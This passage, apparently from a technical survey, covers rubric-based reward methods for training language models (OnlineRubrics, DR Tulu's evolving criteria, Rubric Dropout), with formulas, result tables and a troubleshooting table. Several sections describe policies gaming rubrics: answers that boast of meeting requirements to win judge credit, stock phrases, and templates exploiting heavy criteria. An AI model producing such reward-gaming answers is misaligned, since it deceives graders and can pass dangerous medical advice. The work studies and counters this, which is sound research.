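Here $g_{\text{true}}$ and $g_{\text{rubric}}$ are the gradients under the full and the incomplete reward, and $S$ measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to its parameters. If the only missing criterion is a 5-point one about potassium, the sum is 5, and adding that criterion reduces it to zero. The result assumes that a new criterion belongs to the true standard and has the right weight, since a wrong criterion adds its own error.

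Like other methods that compare answers, OnlineRubrics misses anything that both answers in a pair omit. It is also expensive because it makes nine o3-mini calls per prompt at each step, or about 50,000 over three passes through the expert problems, and must also generate the comparison answers.

### Evolving rubrics in DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) kept useful new criteria instead of starting over. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Models wrote nearly all the rubrics. Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for most questions and wrote criteria that applied throughout training. At each training step, GPT-4.1 compared all the answers in a group, including what the agent had found, and proposed new criteria for strengths and faults.

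After grading, the method drops any added criterion on which every answer got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top few. Unlike o3-mini in OnlineRubrics, GPT-4.1 can use facts from the search results, so a criterion can require a fact that no answer contains.

Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Searching before writing the initial rubric also helped. In a shorter experiment with fixed rubrics, training with search-based criteria gave an average score of 56.7 on four benchmarks, compared with 55.6 for criteria written from the model's memory.

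Adding a criterion to the rubric can suppress an unexpected habit. In one demonstration, researchers trained a policy on a single request for a survey paper, starting with one criterion. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The evolving rubric gained a criterion against it, and the code became rarer. The experiment was deliberately extreme, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

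Pruning by spread can remove a criterion that is needed later. If every answer in a group contains the same false boast, a criterion against boasting gives them all the same score, and the method drops it. Dropping it has no effect at that step, but a later answer without the boast would get no credit for omitting it until the model wrote the criterion again. The pitfalls that experts list should therefore stay in the permanent part of the rubric.

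### Keeping the expert's standard

Every added criterion also reduces the original ones' share of the total. In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a user wants an economical way to make a ring-shaped hydrocarbon from glyoxal. The human-written rubric has 51 points in positive weights, 5 of them for using glyoxal as the starting material. The method added 13 criteria worth another 43 points. One of them, worth 4 points, accepts a different starting material if the answer justifies it by cost or safety. An answer that does this still loses the original 5 points, but they are now 5% of the total instead of 10%.

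In the published list for the method's other version, five of the six new criteria concern protecting nerve cells, which has nothing to do with the question. This may be a mix-up in the figure, but an expert would notice the mismatch at once.

Scores on held-out rubrics rose, so on average the additions did not harm performance on the human-written standard. But the average can rise even if one essential criterion has been loosened. Reviewing every addition isn't practical, because eight new criteria per prompt over three passes comes to about 45,000, more than the 33,554 that people wrote for the expert problems. A developer could queue the new criteria, have experts approve the ones that recur or carry the most weight, and limit how much the rest can add to the reward. The developer should also plot the original expert score separately, so that a fall in it is visible even when the combined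 reward rises.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, from August 2026, leaves the rubric's wording alone and changes which criteria count. At each training step, the method randomly drops a share of the criteria for each prompt, always keeping at least three, and computes the score from the rest:

$$\tilde R_i = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_{ik}}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

The mask $m_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ is kept and 0 if it is dropped. A pitfall criterion counts as met when the answer avoids the pitfall. All answers in a GRPO group share one mask, because answers graded on different criteria can't be meaningfully compared. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" no longer earns a reward at every step, so the policy should have less reason to rely on it.

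A rate of 30% removes two of the seven bicarbonate criteria. The table shows two possible draws, with the score first and the advantage in brackets.

| Criteria dropped | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 (+1.67) | 0.57 (−1.00) | 0.65 (−0.33) | 0.65 (−0.33) |
| Patient data, base deficit | 1.00 (+1.33) | 0.44 (−1.20) | 0.56 (−0.69) | 0.83 (+0.57) |
| Safe dose, reason for partial correction | 0.86 (+0.84) | 0.93 (+1.15) | 0.43 (−0.99) | 0.43 (−0.99) |

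In the first draw, 18 points of weight remain and D earns 15 of them. Its advantage becomes positive because background details no longer count against it. In the second draw, the dangerous answer B ranks first. This happens in only one of the 21 possible draws, but in a real run it would push the policy towards giving 780 mEq.

The paper's mathematics points to the same risk. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout leaves the average advantage unchanged apart from a constant factor. If $f$ is the dropout rate and $p_k$ is the share of the group that meets criterion $k$, dropout adds noise with variance

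$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 (c_{ik}-p_k)^2$$

The variance a criterion adds grows with the square of its weight, so a 5-point criterion adds 25 times as much as a 1-point criterion with the same verdicts. This discourages reliance on any one heavy criterion, but experts give heavy weights to the essentials. *Rubric Dropout* mentions exempting certain criteria from dropout but doesn't test it. For a medical rubric, exempting the essentials and the dangerous pitfalls seems the obvious precaution.

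The experiments used model-written rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the trained policies on out-of-distribution tests, which used prompts and criteria from outside the training set. The dropout columns and the "no dropout" column give average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Test and policy size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% | Best score without dropout, at any step |
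|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout helped late in training, but stopping at the right time would have helped more. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The last column is somewhat inflated because it takes the best of many checks on the test itself, but the gap on ResearchQA is too large to be explained by that selection. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer may stop training too late.

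The medical gains from dropping criteria are uncertain. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter policy twice with a dropout rate of about 50%, and the second run scored 23.1, the same as training without dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower score than dropping none. The gains on ResearchQA are larger and appear at every model size.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because the policy can still earn points from one when the other is removed. For example, the bicarbonate formula and calculation steps overlap, and if dropout removes three of the seven criteria at random, it removes both of these only one time in seven. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than ordinary dropout on ResearchQA.

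Dropout adds no judge calls, since the judge grades the full rubric anyway. But it can't supply a missing criterion, so any subset of the bicarbonate rubric will still omit potassium. It also doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the 8-billion-parameter medical run with about half the criteria dropped, the overclaim fraction (the share of all criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected) was still 37%, compared with 40% without dropout.

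The same experiment tested a version of POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria that separate the policy's current answers. The resulting policy scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below the 28.2 without any remedy. The difference is small and comes from one run, but the criteria given more weight may be the ones that the policy is learning to game. DR Tulu's pruning also favours criteria with a wide spread of scores, so developers who copy it should watch for gaming of those criteria.

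### From symptom to remedy

Yang and colleagues suggest combining rubric repair with methods that act during training, but did not test this. It is safer to make one change at a time, restart from the last good version of the policy, and have experts compare the answers without using the rubric.

| What the developer sees | First remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger judge rejects credit that the training judge gives | Split compound criteria, require quotations, or replace the judge | Errors that no criterion covers |
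| Answers praise themselves or claim to meet the requirements | Add a criterion against it, with a penalty larger than the boast can earn | New tricks, and a judge that believes the boast |
| Experts find a dangerous error in an answer with full marks | Add a heavy pitfall, then attack the other rubrics for similar gaps | Errors that neither the attacker nor the experts think of |
| Unexpected habits appear during training and differ between prompts | Extract new criteria from current answers and have experts review them | Omissions that all the answers share |
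| The same template appears on many prompts and outside scores fall | Return to the best version; if training must continue, drop 30% to 50% of the non-essential criteria at each step | Missing criteria and most judge errors |
| Answers grow longer while errors stay as common | Add criteria for likely errors and a word limit, and group essential criteria | False claims in short answers |
| Every answer gets full marks, and experts agree that the answers are good | Refine the rubric on the best answers, or retire the prompt | Faults that the best answers share |
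| The combined reward rises while the score on the experts' own criteria falls | Remove the added criteria and restore only those that experts approve | Gaps in the experts' original rubric |
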